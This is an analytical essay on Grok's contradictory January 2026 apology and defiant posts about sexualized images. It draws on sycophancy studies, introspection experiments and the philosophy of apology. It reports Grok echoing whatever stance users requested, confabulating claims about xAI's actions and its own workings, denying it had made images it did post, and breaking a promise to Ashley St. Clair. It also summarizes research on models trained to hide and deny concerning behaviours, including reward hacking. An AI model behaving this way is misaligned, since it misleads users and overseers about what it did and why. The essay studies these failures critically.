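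## Why did Grok both apologize and refuse to, and what could it know?

Grok posted the apology and the defiant post within about a day of each other. Orland (2026), in *No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images*, dates the defiant post to the night of Thursday, January 1, and remarks that a person who published both would look disingenuous at best. Two users had asked Grok for opposite texts, and it is ordinary for a language model to produce both.

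### How a request becomes a reply

When a user tags @grok, X's software combines the system prompt, the posts in the thread and the user's request into one text for the model. It also adds the results of any X or web search. The model continues this text piece by piece, so the first words of a reply limit what can sensibly follow.

The same request can also produce different replies on different tries, because the model picks each piece of text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most probable piece. The model can draw only on the text it receives and what training left in its internal numbers. It has no memory of yesterday's conversations unless the software adds them to that text.

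Most of the apology's facts were already in the thread, and Grok was asked to include them. Orland gives the fullest wording of the request, which asked for a heartfelt note "that explains what happened to anyone lacking context". The word "heartfelt" made it likely that the note would express regret from its opening line. Organizations that apologize in public usually say what went wrong and promise to deal with it, and Grok's note followed that pattern with "a failure in safeguards" and "xAI is reviewing".

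The other user told Grok to "issue a defiant non-apology". Mentioning the girls' ages or federal law would have undercut a defiant note about this image, and Grok left both out. It wrote that "some folks got upset" and added "big deal". The wording of the request influenced which facts Grok included, as well as the tone and the attitude it attributed to xAI.

This was not a controlled experiment, since only one reply to each request is known and the apology was already in the thread when the second user wrote. To separate the effect of the wording from chance, someone would have to run both requests many times in the same thread. But the instructions were so explicit that their wording was very probably the main reason the replies differed.

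### Sycophancy

Grok was following users' instructions when it wrote the apology and the defiant post. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear, matters more for the safeguards post, because that user had not told Grok what to write. Belanger (2026) reports in *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* that the user wrote that xAI's failure to respond seemed to violate the law, and Grok agreed. The user was right about the images, so Grok was not wrong to agree, but its reply largely followed the complaint.

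Researchers measure sycophancy by changing how a user asks a question but not its subject. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models, including several versions of Grok, on 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Each decision had two options and no correct answer. Parikh presented each option in turn as the user's choice, so that a model's own preference canceled out. When the user claimed to have settled on an option before asking whether it was better, agreement averaged 24 percentage points higher than with a neutral question, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

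Small changes in phrasing also mattered. Models agreed about 27 points more often when the user ended with "maybe?" than with "right?". Many newer models agreed less often with "right?" than with the neutral question. Compared with that question, "right?" raised agreement by 11 points in Grok 4.3 but lowered it by 3 in Grok 4.7. Training seems to have made some models resist this particular way of seeking agreement, since the models that clearly resisted "right?" still agreed with a user who simply stated a preference.

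*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) compared six models' answers under opposite framings and found that the answers shifted more when the user sounded more committed. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Having them consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero. Users on X made a crude version of the study's comparison when they asked Grok for remorse and then for defiance.

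A developer's choices about personality can make the problem worse. Training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic, according to work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in *Nature*, cited in *Pander Score* (2026).

### Why Grok refused dril

Grok did not always write what a user wanted. In an exchange Belanger prints, the humorist dril asked it to "backpedal on this apology" and to tell its critics that they were "the real pedophiles". Grok answered, "No can do—my apology stands", and added that name-calling was not its style on such a serious matter.

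Techdirt correctly wrote that Grok will generate an apology if someone asks for one. The refusal is a counterexample to Orland's broader description of a machine that works to give "any answer that will satisfy you". A developer's later training, often on examples and ratings of good and bad answers, leaves tendencies that hold across many different requests. A common one is to avoid accusing people of serious crimes.

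dril had asked for exactly such an accusation, whereas the request for a defiant non-apology asked only for an attitude. That difference is probably enough to explain why Grok obeyed one user and refused the other. The thread may have helped, because a reply that stands by an apology is a natural continuation of a conversation that contains one.

Parikh's results support the idea that models have stable tendencies as well as a sensitivity to wording. Parikh ranked the models by how strongly "right?" affected them, and the order was similar under different versions of the question, with a correlation of 0.79 between two of the versions and 0.56 between another pair. Parikh also tested four series of open models before and after the later training, and found that none of them clearly favored "maybe?" over "right?" until after that training, when all of them did.

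Grok might well have refused to call people pedophiles even if no one had ever asked it for an apology, so "My apology stands" may not reflect a considered decision, though it sounds like one. No one seems to have published repeated trials of dril's request, and Grok might have given in on another try.

### What Grok could read

Grok's January posts made claims about public matters, Grok's own behavior and workings, and what people at xAI were doing. It had very different ways of getting each kind of claim right.

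On public matters, Grok could draw on the thread, its training and any search results, which were enough for a roughly correct summary of the law. It had only the same sources for what the @grok account had posted, because a model's internal numbers don't include a log of its replies. When Grok wrote "I've reviewed recent interactions", that could be true only if the software had searched for those posts and given them to the model.

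Searching can also lead a chatbot back to its own guesses. After X briefly suspended Grok's account in August 2025, a user asked Grok why. The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025) quotes the reply, in which Grok called the reason unclear but then cited deleted posts where "Grok itself claimed" that remarks about Gaza were to blame. Similarly, after news outlets reported in January that xAI had identified lapses, Grok could have found those reports and repeated them as confirmation, although there is no evidence that it did.

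The system prompt is another text that Grok can read, and it sometimes contains information the public doesn't have. In February 2025 it included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Grok told users about the instruction, according to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed the instruction and said an employee had added it without asking anyone. Grok was right about the instruction because it could read it in the system prompt.

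### What a model can report about itself

Questions about why a model did something are harder, because the answer is usually not in any text it has received. To answer them, the model would need to detect its own internal states, an ability called introspection. Without it, the model can only confabulate, or give a plausible account of causes or events without access to the facts.

People also confabulate reasons for what they do. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably had not caused those choices. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, discusses these experiments alongside similar results for AI. When researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt, models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

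Even a correct self-report does not prove introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter test, in which the model must report its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation. For example, Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model had correctly identified its own temperature setting after writing a sentence. But Song and colleagues, as recounted in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), found that a model asked for a "factual" sentence generally reported a low temperature. They also found that a different model could judge the setting equally well from the prompt and the sentence, so the first model was apparently relying on the same clues.

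The best-known evidence for real introspection comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded the pattern of internal activity that a concept such as "bread" produces in a model. He then added that pattern to the model's activity and asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought". Since he knew what he had added, he could check the answer.

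At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text about bread.

Lindsey stresses that the model still failed in most trials. The successes also depended on his explaining the experiment to the model beforehand. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. Users on X who ask Grok to explain itself do much the same. Lindsey warns that even in the successful trials, the model may have invented details such as how the thought felt.

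Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model could tell which words it had meant to write. He inserted an out-of-place "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, and the model later called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activity just before the word, the model accepted it as intentional. The model had apparently relied on its earlier internal state, which is a kind of introspection. But its account was false, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the pattern.

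Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on where in the network they injected the concept, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54 percent of trials but named the right concept in at most 14 percent. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models could tell something was odd and then made up what it was.

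The reports of an injection were not entirely trustworthy either. Under one setting, Qwen claimed in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still regard the detection as real because Qwen claimed to detect a thought more often than that.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are more skeptical. They added trials in which they pushed the model toward a concept through the wording of the prompt, without altering its internal activity. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two situations. Singh and colleagues infer that the models were reacting to anything unusual, not monitoring their internal states as such. They could not rerun the experiment on Lindsey's own model, which was not available outside Anthropic.

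Other results are more favorable. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have some privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would behave, though success on one task does not necessarily carry over to another. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces introspective ability to the later stages of training. An early version of Google's open model Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. The finished version made no false claims but detected only 10.8 percent of weak injections. Suppressing the internal pattern behind refusals raised detection to 63.8 percent and false claims to 7.3 percent. So a developer's training affects both how readily and how accurately a chatbot reports on itself.

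The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. That seems fair, although the numbers do not apply directly to Grok, because Lindsey tested only Claude models and Lederman and Mahowald tested only Qwen and Llama. Still, given these results, it is unreasonable to accept a chatbot's explanation of its own behavior without some independent check.

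### Training models to report on themselves

Developers may be able to improve these reports. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of a model to have known habits, such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained a small add-on that made the copies describe their habits when asked. They tested it on 56 other models trained to behave in a concerning way and to deny it. Given ten guesses per model, an automated investigator using the add-on identified the hidden behavior 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next-best method.

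The add-on did less well with causes. One model had 52 implanted habits that all served a hidden goal of exploiting the scoring system used in its training. With the add-on, the model reported 16 of the habits, compared with 2 for the unmodified model, but the goal never appeared in the model's reports. False reports are another problem, though *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a related method that roughly halves them.

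In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model can say how its answer would change if the prompt were different, a question closer to the apology. They trained a small Qwen model to predict, for example, whether it would drop an answer if the user's hint were removed, or judge a person's conduct differently if someone else told the story. The training examples described the model's original behavior, though that behavior shifted somewhat during training.

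After the shift, the model's explanations mostly matched its new behavior. When its old and new behavior called for different explanations, it gave the one that fit the new behavior in 79 percent of cases involving hints and 82 percent of cases involving personal conduct. For predictions about when it would refuse a request, the figure was 63 percent.

With this kind of training, Grok might have been able to add to its apology that it would have written the opposite for a user who wanted that. Readers would have found this useful, but they still would not have learned whether xAI was reviewing the incident.

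### What was happening inside xAI

Better introspection cannot fill that gap. It would give a model access to its own internal states, which don't record a conversation between two engineers at xAI. Grok would have information about such a conversation only if somebody supplied it. xAI could write it into the system prompt, train the model on it, publish it where a search would find it, or connect Grok to internal records such as a list of faults under repair.

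The only known item that fits is xAI employee Parsa Tajik's public reply of January 1 about tightening the guardrails. Grok could have found it before writing the safeguards post on January 2, but probably not before writing the apology.

One of Lindsey's conditions for introspection is that a report must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The same condition can be applied to Grok's sentence about urgent fixes. If Grok had no inside information, its system prompt, the thread and the complaint would have been the same even if nobody at xAI had looked at the problem by the morning of January 2, and Grok would very probably have written the same sentence. In that case the sentence is no evidence of what the staff were doing, even if it was true.

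xAI may have added a line about the images to the system prompt without telling anyone. Its published prompts have not always matched the real ones, so the public record cannot rule this out. The contradictory replies later that Friday count against it, though, since a line about lapses should have made Grok less likely to tell other users that its safeguards were working.

### Grok's explanations of itself in 2025

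Grok had explained its own behavior before, and on two occasions xAI or Musk also gave an explanation, which can be compared with Grok's. On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

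When users asked why, Grok wrote that it "appears I was instructed" to address the topic, according to CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025). CNBC got similar answers from several accounts. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) quotes an answer that named xAI. By Thursday morning, Grok was denying that anyone had programmed it to promote harmful ideologies.

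Later that Thursday, xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI added that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports.

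Grok was right that there had been an instruction, probably because it could read it in its system prompt. It was less reliable about who wrote the instruction and whether they had permission, which a prompt does not normally record. Its phrase "My creators at xAI" suggests that the company made the decision, but xAI denied this. When the AI expert David Caswell asked who might have changed the prompt, Grok named Musk as the "most likely" culprit, according to AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*. Nothing public shows that this was more than a guess.

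Grok also gave what it presented as the wording of the instruction, including the phrase "accept the narrative". xAI never disclosed how the instruction had been changed, so outsiders cannot check the quotation. The explanation for Thursday's denial is just as simple, since xAI had reversed the modification and the line was no longer there for Grok to read.

The suspension of Grok's account on August 11, 2025, was harder for the chatbot to explain, because a system prompt would not ordinarily contain the reason. Grok told some users that X had suspended it for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, found a reply in French that attributed the suspension to statistics about homicide and race, and one in Portuguese that suggested "bugs or mass reports". NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X?* quotes a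 reply in which Grok claimed that it "was never suspended" and that a screenshot of the suspension was fake. Grok told an AFP reporter that an update in July had loosened its filters and that "Musk and xAI are censoring me".

Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and wrote, "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended." PC Gamer accepted this and observed that Grok had produced the kind of reason people often give for a suspension. Musk's explanation deserves some caution, because he had an interest in playing the matter down and Gizmodo (2025) reports that X vaguely cited "inappropriate posts". But he was almost certainly right that Grok didn't know, since its answers contradicted one another and several of them had to be false. The Portuguese reply came closest to Musk's version, but there is no reason to think Grok had better information when it wrote that one.

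Less than five months after Musk's remark, Grok began telling users what xAI was doing about the images. By then it was also making basic mistakes about itself, according to *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), Berger Montague's class action complaint. On January 3, the plaintiff found that the @grok account had posted an altered picture of her, and she complained to Grok. Grok allegedly denied making the picture or posting any images since January 1, and claimed it could not generate or edit images.

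This is the plaintiff's version, and the complaint does not reproduce the conversation. If it is accurate, the last two denials were false, since Grok's account was posting hundreds of thousands of images a day. Most likely, the software had given the model neither a record of the account's posts nor a description of its image tools. Grok still told her it was sorry this was happening and called it "invasive".

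## Can a chatbot apologize at all?

Grok's note about the image of the two girls contained the words "I deeply regret" and "I'm sorry". A person who writes such words to someone they have harmed has usually apologized. Many philosophers doubt that a chatbot can do the same, and their reasons depend on what an apology is for.

### What an apology does

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Apology* describes growing agreement on the basic elements of an apology. The offender acknowledges that the act happened and was wrong, takes responsibility for it, expresses remorse, and says they intend not to do it again. The injured person is then free to accept or reject the apology.

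An apology is also an action. The British philosopher J. L. Austin called an utterance "performative" if saying it in the right circumstances does something. For example, when an umpire calls a player out, the player is out. As Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz point out in *Chatbot apologies* (2025), Austin thought "I apologize" was a clear example.

Austin described two ways a performative can go wrong. If a spectator shouts "out", the player isn't out, because spectators have no power to make the call. Austin called this a misfire. If somebody makes a promise while secretly intending to break it, they have still promised, and Austin called that an abuse. By this standard an insincere apology is still an apology, so the harder question about Grok is whether its post was a misfire.

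*More than Words* (Helmreich, 2013) examines why victims can reasonably demand an apology even when they already know that the offender is sorry. Helmreich argues that a wrongdoer treats the victim as someone it is acceptable to wrong in that way, and that this treatment continues until something reverses it. By apologizing, the offender starts to treat the victim as someone who deserved better and commits to continuing. Helmreich calls this taking a stance. It requires no particular feeling, but it does require a speaker who will behave differently afterward.

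### Twelve features of a full apology

The philosopher Nick Smith gave the strictest account of apology in 2008. He listed twelve features of the fullest kind, which he called a "categorical apology". The table compares these features with the apology post.

| Feature | What the apology post contains | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Acknowledges the facts | The date, the girls' estimated ages and the nature of the image | Yes |
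| 2. Accepts responsibility | "I generated and shared", but also "based on a user's prompt" | Partly |
| 3. Comes from a party with the standing to accept blame | Grok produced the image, but xAI built and controlled the tool | Doubtful |
| 4. Acknowledges each harm | The making and sharing of the image, then only "any harm caused" | Partly |
| 5. Identifies the moral principles | "Ethical standards" and US law, without saying why such images are wrong | Partly |
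| 6. Rests on principles the apologizer shares with the victim | Agreement in words, though Grok called the image "just pixels" for another user | Doubtful |
| 7. Recognizes the victim as a moral agent | A description of the girls, with nothing addressed to them | No |
| 8. Expresses unconditional regret | "I deeply regret", though "any harm" leaves open whether there was any | Partly |
| 9. Reaches the victim | A note to the "Community", posted in reply to an onlooker | No sign of it |
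| 10. Commits the apologizer to reform and redress | A statement that xAI is reviewing, with no promise from Grok and no offer to the girls | Doubtful |
| 11. Has sincere intentions behind it | A text in the tone a user had requested | No |
| 12. Comes with appropriate emotions | Words of regret | No evidence |

The post does better than a recorded message that apologizes to callers on hold. Magnus and colleagues credit such a message with two of the features and perhaps one or two more. The user's request explains part of the difference. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanatory apologies, which say how the wrong came about, from empathic ones, which focus on regret and the victim's suffering. Grok's user asked for both by requesting a heartfelt note that also explained what happened.

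Better wording would have raised the score further. A user could have told Grok to address the girls directly, describe what the image might do to them and leave out the word "any", and Grok would probably have done so. But no rewording could have given Grok standing, sincere intentions or emotions, because those depend on the speaker. The eleventh feature excludes people who are "just saying what they have been told to say", which fairly describes how the apology post came about.

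A low score doesn't settle whether the post was an apology. Smith called his list "a kind of benchmark for apologetic meaning", though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as conditions that a proper apology has to meet. Many ordinary human apologies would also score low. Someone who mumbles "sorry" after stepping on a stranger's foot has apologized without identifying a moral principle.

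### Grok's promise to Ashley St. Clair

Commitment to reform is the easiest of the post's weak features for an outsider to check, because it concerns later behavior. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in mid-January over sexually explicit fakes of her. *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, a PBS broadcast (Landers, Cuevas and Craig), includes what she told CBS about her complaint to Grok. She said the chatbot confirmed that she did not consent and told her, "I will no longer produce these images," but then produced more of them, which became more explicit.

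St. Clair was a plaintiff recalling the exchange in an interview, so the wording may be inexact, but her account fits how the @grok system worked. A person who broke such a promise to her would have lied, forgotten or changed their mind. Grok probably did none of these, because its promise stayed in her thread and the model would have had no record of it when other users asked for pictures of her.

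xAI could have made the promise effective, for instance by blocking edits of her photographs. That would have taken a decision by people at the company, and Grok's reply to her gave no sign that anyone there had made one.

This leaves St. Clair with a promise that nobody seems to have made. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that such cases will be common. A promise normally creates an obligation to a particular person, who can demand that the speaker keep it. Chatbots produce the words of a promise but do not seem able to take on the obligation, and Löhr thinks it is often unreasonable to pass it to the company. His main example is an imaginary home assistant that learns from its owner. The manual warns that it will make mistakes for about a year, so the owner has little reason to complain about coming home to a cold dinner.

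The example does not fit Grok well. The owner of the home assistant accepted its mistakes by buying it, but St. Clair had not accepted that strangers might use a chatbot to undress her. Löhr also says that companies must answer for racist or sexist output, because they are responsible for it and can fix it. The same surely applies to sexualized pictures of real people.

### The argument that chatbots cannot apologize

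Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz make the most direct case against chatbot apologies. They argue that a genuine apology requires both linguistic agency and moral agency, and that chatbots have neither. On their account, a chatbot that lacked only one still could not apologize.

Linguistic agency is the ability to mean something by one's words. On a common view, a speaker who states something must be able to believe it and intend to communicate it. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) illustrates the point with ants that happen to spell out a sentence about the capital of Chad in the sand. The sentence is true, but the ants haven't told anyone anything.

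Magnus and colleagues think an apology requires more than a statement does. The speaker needs the social standing to perform the act, as the umpire does, and also needs beliefs about itself as "I". A person who hears someone else say "I am angry" understands that the speaker is angry and doesn't conclude "I am angry" about themselves. A chatbot writes "I" because the word is common in its training text, and in their view this doesn't give it such beliefs.

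Grok's apology shows how unclear the word "I" can be. A language model wrote "I generated and shared an AI image," but an image model produced the picture and an automatic system posted it. The language model was only one part of the product called Grok.

Magnus and colleagues argue that an apology can repair a relationship only if each side recognizes the other as a moral agent, one that can answer for its conduct and decide to change it. They say that chatbots cannot make plans or develop long-term relationships. Chatbots also tend to apologize whenever a user complains, even if the complaint is unjustified. A person who did that might avoid conflict, but their apologies would mean little.

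They conclude that even a sophisticated chatbot produces "at most a rote apology", comparable to the recorded message on the telephone. This is open to some dispute, because a rote apology may still be a very weak apology. They allow that it can have value as politeness but deny that it can serve the moral purpose of an apology after a serious wrong, a failure that in Austin's terms is a misfire.

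### Make-believe

People could perhaps treat a chatbot's words as an apology without believing that they are one. The philosopher Mallory (2023) makes a similar proposal about chatbot statements, arguing that people who talk to chatbots are engaged in make-believe and need not be deluded. They treat the output as though a speaker were telling them something. The result is a quasi-assertion, which functions as a statement although nobody has stated anything.

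Magnus and colleagues accept this for the sake of argument and explain it with two kinds of pretending. A child who climbs on a couch and calls it a fire truck cares about the imaginary truck, and a chair or a bathtub would do as well. Someone who tells a friend to find Orion's belt and look up from there is also pretending, since there is no hunter in the sky, but does so to point the friend to real stars. Pretending that a chatbot is telling you a museum's opening hours is like the second case, because you learn the real hours if the chatbot is reliable.

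A user who pretends that a chatbot has apologized imagines that it feels regret and has taken responsibility, and so learns only about an imaginary character. Magnus and colleagues add that makers of companion chatbots do not always present them as a game. The company behind Replika, for example, advertises it as a companion "who cares", which invites customers to believe in the character.

Grok's note supports the distinction because it mixed statements with an apology. Its statements about the date of the image, the estimated ages and xAI's review were all quasi-assertions, though the last was unreliable. Reporters and other readers could check the date and ages, or at least look for other evidence, but "I'm sorry" gave them nothing to check.

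A pretended apology might comfort a victim, which would be a real benefit, but only if the victim joined in the pretense. The two girls had not asked for the note, and no one knows whether they ever saw it.

Magnus and colleagues accept that the pretense could be useful with a different kind of chatbot. If the chatbot apologized more strongly for worse mistakes and refused when it had done nothing wrong, users could judge from its apologies how serious a problem was. Grok did not meet this condition in January, when it wrote an apology for one user and a defiant refusal for another about the same image.

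### Do chatbots have beliefs and intentions?

Williams and Bayne infer from experiments on language models that chatbots probably have states somewhat like beliefs, and that something like intention is also possible. In two of Meta's Llama models, researchers found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Other researchers found compact internal patterns that stood for tasks, such as translating into Spanish, and could start or interrupt a task by manipulating its pattern.

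Williams and Bayne think that chatbots make proto-assertions, an intermediate category between making statements in the full sense and making none. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day. The toddler may not fully understand the word or the listener's state of mind, but it seems wrong to say that the child has told us nothing. They place chatbots in the same category as the toddler, although for different reasons.

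Tiehen argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that language models cannot perform speech acts at all, because speech acts require understanding that other people have minds. Models cannot gain that understanding, in Tiehen's view, because they cannot learn causal relations. Williams and Bayne agree that the models they discuss reason poorly about other minds. They reply that children under three arguably lack the full ability too, so its absence should not rule out a partial form of speech.

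A further objection comes from Butlin and Viebahn, who argue in *AI assertion* that only something others can sanction can make assertions. As Williams and Bayne explain this, people must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Some chatbots may meet the first two conditions, since developers adjust them in response to human ratings. But a thermometer that recalibrated itself after enough users pressed a complaint button would meet them too, and losing credibility does not seem to be bad for either the thermometer or the chatbot.

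If proto-assertion exists, there may be proto-apology too. Parents tell a toddler who has hit another child to say sorry long before the toddler understands what the word commits them to, and most people would hesitate to call that apology meaningless. But the toddler can remember the incident and gradually learn not to hit, whereas writing a note of regret did not in itself change Grok's model. A parent is also usually there to apologize properly and prevent a repeat.

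Belief-like states therefore weaken the first part of the argument by Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz but don't defeat it. A model could represent the sentence "the image broke the rules" as true without representing itself as the one to blame. Even the more favorable introspection experiments show that models have only patchy access to their own internal states, and accepting responsibility requires much more than that.

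### Memory and changed behavior

The argument about moral agency relies partly on technical limits that can change. Magnus and colleagues observed that many chatbots kept nothing between conversations, although better versions kept some information. Löhr notes that Replika already remembers what its user has told it. A chatbot with lasting memory could store a promise and consult it before each reply.

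Ordinary memory of this kind would not have helped St. Clair. With it, Grok could have retrieved its promise when she wrote to it again, but the requests for pictures of her came from other people. Keeping that promise would have required a record that applied to every user and to the image tool. Developers can build such a record, which would amount to a blocklist.

Magnus and colleagues' second reply is that a chatbot that performs better after apologizing has not necessarily had a change of heart, so the improvement may have nothing to do with the apology. This is true, but people also judge each other's changes of heart largely by what happens next. If a stored promise caused a chatbot to refuse later requests, it would do much of what a human promise does. The remaining difference would be even smaller on Helmreich's account, in which commitments and dispositions to act matter more than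 feelings.

Magnus and colleagues concede that a better chatbot might credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors, which would give it something like Smith's tenth feature. It might also match its expressions of remorse to the seriousness of the harm. They maintain that it would still not feel remorse or take responsibility.

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether apologies by AI models predict what the models do next. Two copies of the same model played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In the standard version, each player received 2 penalty points if both cooperated and 6 if neither did. A player who betrayed a cooperating partner received none, and the partner received 10.

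The researchers told each copy how the previous round had supposedly gone and asked whether it wanted to apologize. They then showed each copy the other's answer and asked for its next move. Across 8,160 of these games, the four models behaved very differently from one another.

After betraying a cooperating partner, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologized. GPT-5.5 then cooperated on the next move in about 96 percent of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 99 percent. They rarely apologized when they had been the one betrayed, so their apologies came close to the informative kind that Magnus and colleagues had in mind. But the two models so rarely failed to apologize after betraying a partner that it is hard to tell whether apologizing itself made any difference.

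After betraying the other player, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated about 73 percent of the time if it had apologized and 41 percent if it had not. Mistral Large 3 showed the opposite pattern after both players had betrayed each other, cooperating about 49 percent of the time with an apology and 94 percent without one. It also apologized when the other player had betrayed it. In the 30 games of this type where it had no information about earlier rounds, both copies apologized and then defected every time.

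A chatbot's apology can therefore be good evidence of what the chatbot will do next, no evidence, or evidence of the opposite, depending on the model and the situation. Ufeoshi and colleagues did not test Grok, and they warn that their results do not show that apologizing caused the later behavior. Their procedure also made consistency easier than X did, because the prompt for each model's next move included whether it had apologized, while Grok's next request usually came from a stranger in a different thread.

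In a further 480 games, a model that apologized could also take over some of its opponent's penalty points. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini did this after a one-sided betrayal, both players then cooperated. This did not happen with Claude or Mistral. Grok had no equivalent way to compensate anybody on X. It could not pay the girls' families and had no evident power to close the image tool.

### What a company has that Grok lacked

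Companies have money and control over their products, but like chatbots, they have no feelings in the ordinary sense. If Grok could not apologize because it has no remorse, it might seem that xAI could not have apologized either.

Koehn (2013), in *Why Saying “I’m Sorry” Isn’t Good Enough*, replies that corporate apologies have a different purpose from personal ones. Remorse is a physical feeling and a company has no body, so it makes no sense to demand remorse from the company itself. It can still name the wrong, accept responsibility and give people reason to trust its future conduct. Akio Toyoda apologized for quality failures at Toyota that dated from before he ran the company. The head of Domino's Pizza apologized after two employees filmed themselves contaminating food. Koehn notes that he showed anger at the employees and determination to protect customers, and she doesn't think he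 needed to feel remorse for something he had not done.

Others have defended the possibility of corporate apologies on different grounds. In *On the Possibility of Corporate Apologies*, Cohen and Samp (2013) reject the objection that companies cannot apologize because they act only through their members. In *Corporate Apologies*, Cohen adds that an act can be an apology even if it lacks some features of other apologies. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sincerity of a collective apology should be measured by what follows from it, such as compensation or changes in the group's practices.

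Wringe (2024), in *Who Are “We” to Apologize?*, is less willing to do without emotion. People normally judge whether an apology is sincere partly by the feelings behind it, and Smith thinks that an apology without regret tends to mean less. One response is to look for something in a company that functions as an emotion. Hess and Björnsson, in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, argue that if companies are agents at all, they can have the capacities for knowledge and motivation associated with guilt.

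A company may not be a moral agent. In discussing Mitsubishi's apology to Murphy, a former Allied prisoner of war, LeBar (2019) warns against concluding too quickly that the company is a moral agent. That conclusion comes naturally because both Murphy and the executives treated the matter as a grave moral wrong by the company.

These defenses of corporate apology also partly support the idea that a chatbot can apologize. If a company can apologize without feeling anything, a lack of feeling does not by itself disqualify Grok. And if a company's internal workings can serve the function of guilt, those of some future AI system might too. The case against Grok's apology has to rest on other differences between Grok and a company, which were large in January 2026.

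A company's apology has to come from someone with standing, meaning a representative with the authority to speak for it, and no one is known to have given Grok that authority. Wringe allows that one party can sometimes apologize for another, as parents do for their children. He thinks this is most plausible when the two are closely related and something prevents the wrongdoer from apologizing in person. Nothing prevented xAI from apologizing itself, since its staff could have posted from the same account. The comparison with parents would better fit xAI apologizing for what Grok had done.

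The company could also make repairs. Cohen regards an apology as an offer to repair a wrong, and Wringe asks what kind of offer it is if no one can fulfill it. xAI and X could have withdrawn the image tool, searched for copies of the picture, and tried to contact the girls' families, while Grok could only mention someone else's review.

Finally, a company has people whom others can hold to a promise. Reporters can question an executive about it a month later, and shareholders or regulators can press for an answer. A company that breaks a promise may lose customers or money, so it can meet the condition that Butlin and Viebahn find missing in chatbots.

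xAI's apology of July 2025 for Grok's antisemitic posts shows the difference, since it appeared on the same account. The Blaze's *Grok issues a formal apology* quotes the repair that the company reported: "We removed the deprecated code and refactored the entire system." xAI also published revised system prompts. The Decoder nevertheless called its explanation "a flimsy excuse" and complained that outsiders still could not see how the company controlled the model. By Smith's standard the apology had obvious weaknesses, including the blame it placed on an update. But it came from people who could change the code and whom critics could challenge about it.

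No comparable apology from X or xAI to the two girls has come to light.

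## What would make a chatbot's words the company's words?

A company can speak only through a person or a machine. When a press officer reads out a statement drafted by lawyers and approved by the chief executive, newspapers normally report that the company said it. The safeguards post would count as xAI's word in the same sense if it had a similar connection to the people in charge of xAI.

### Three roles in one speaker

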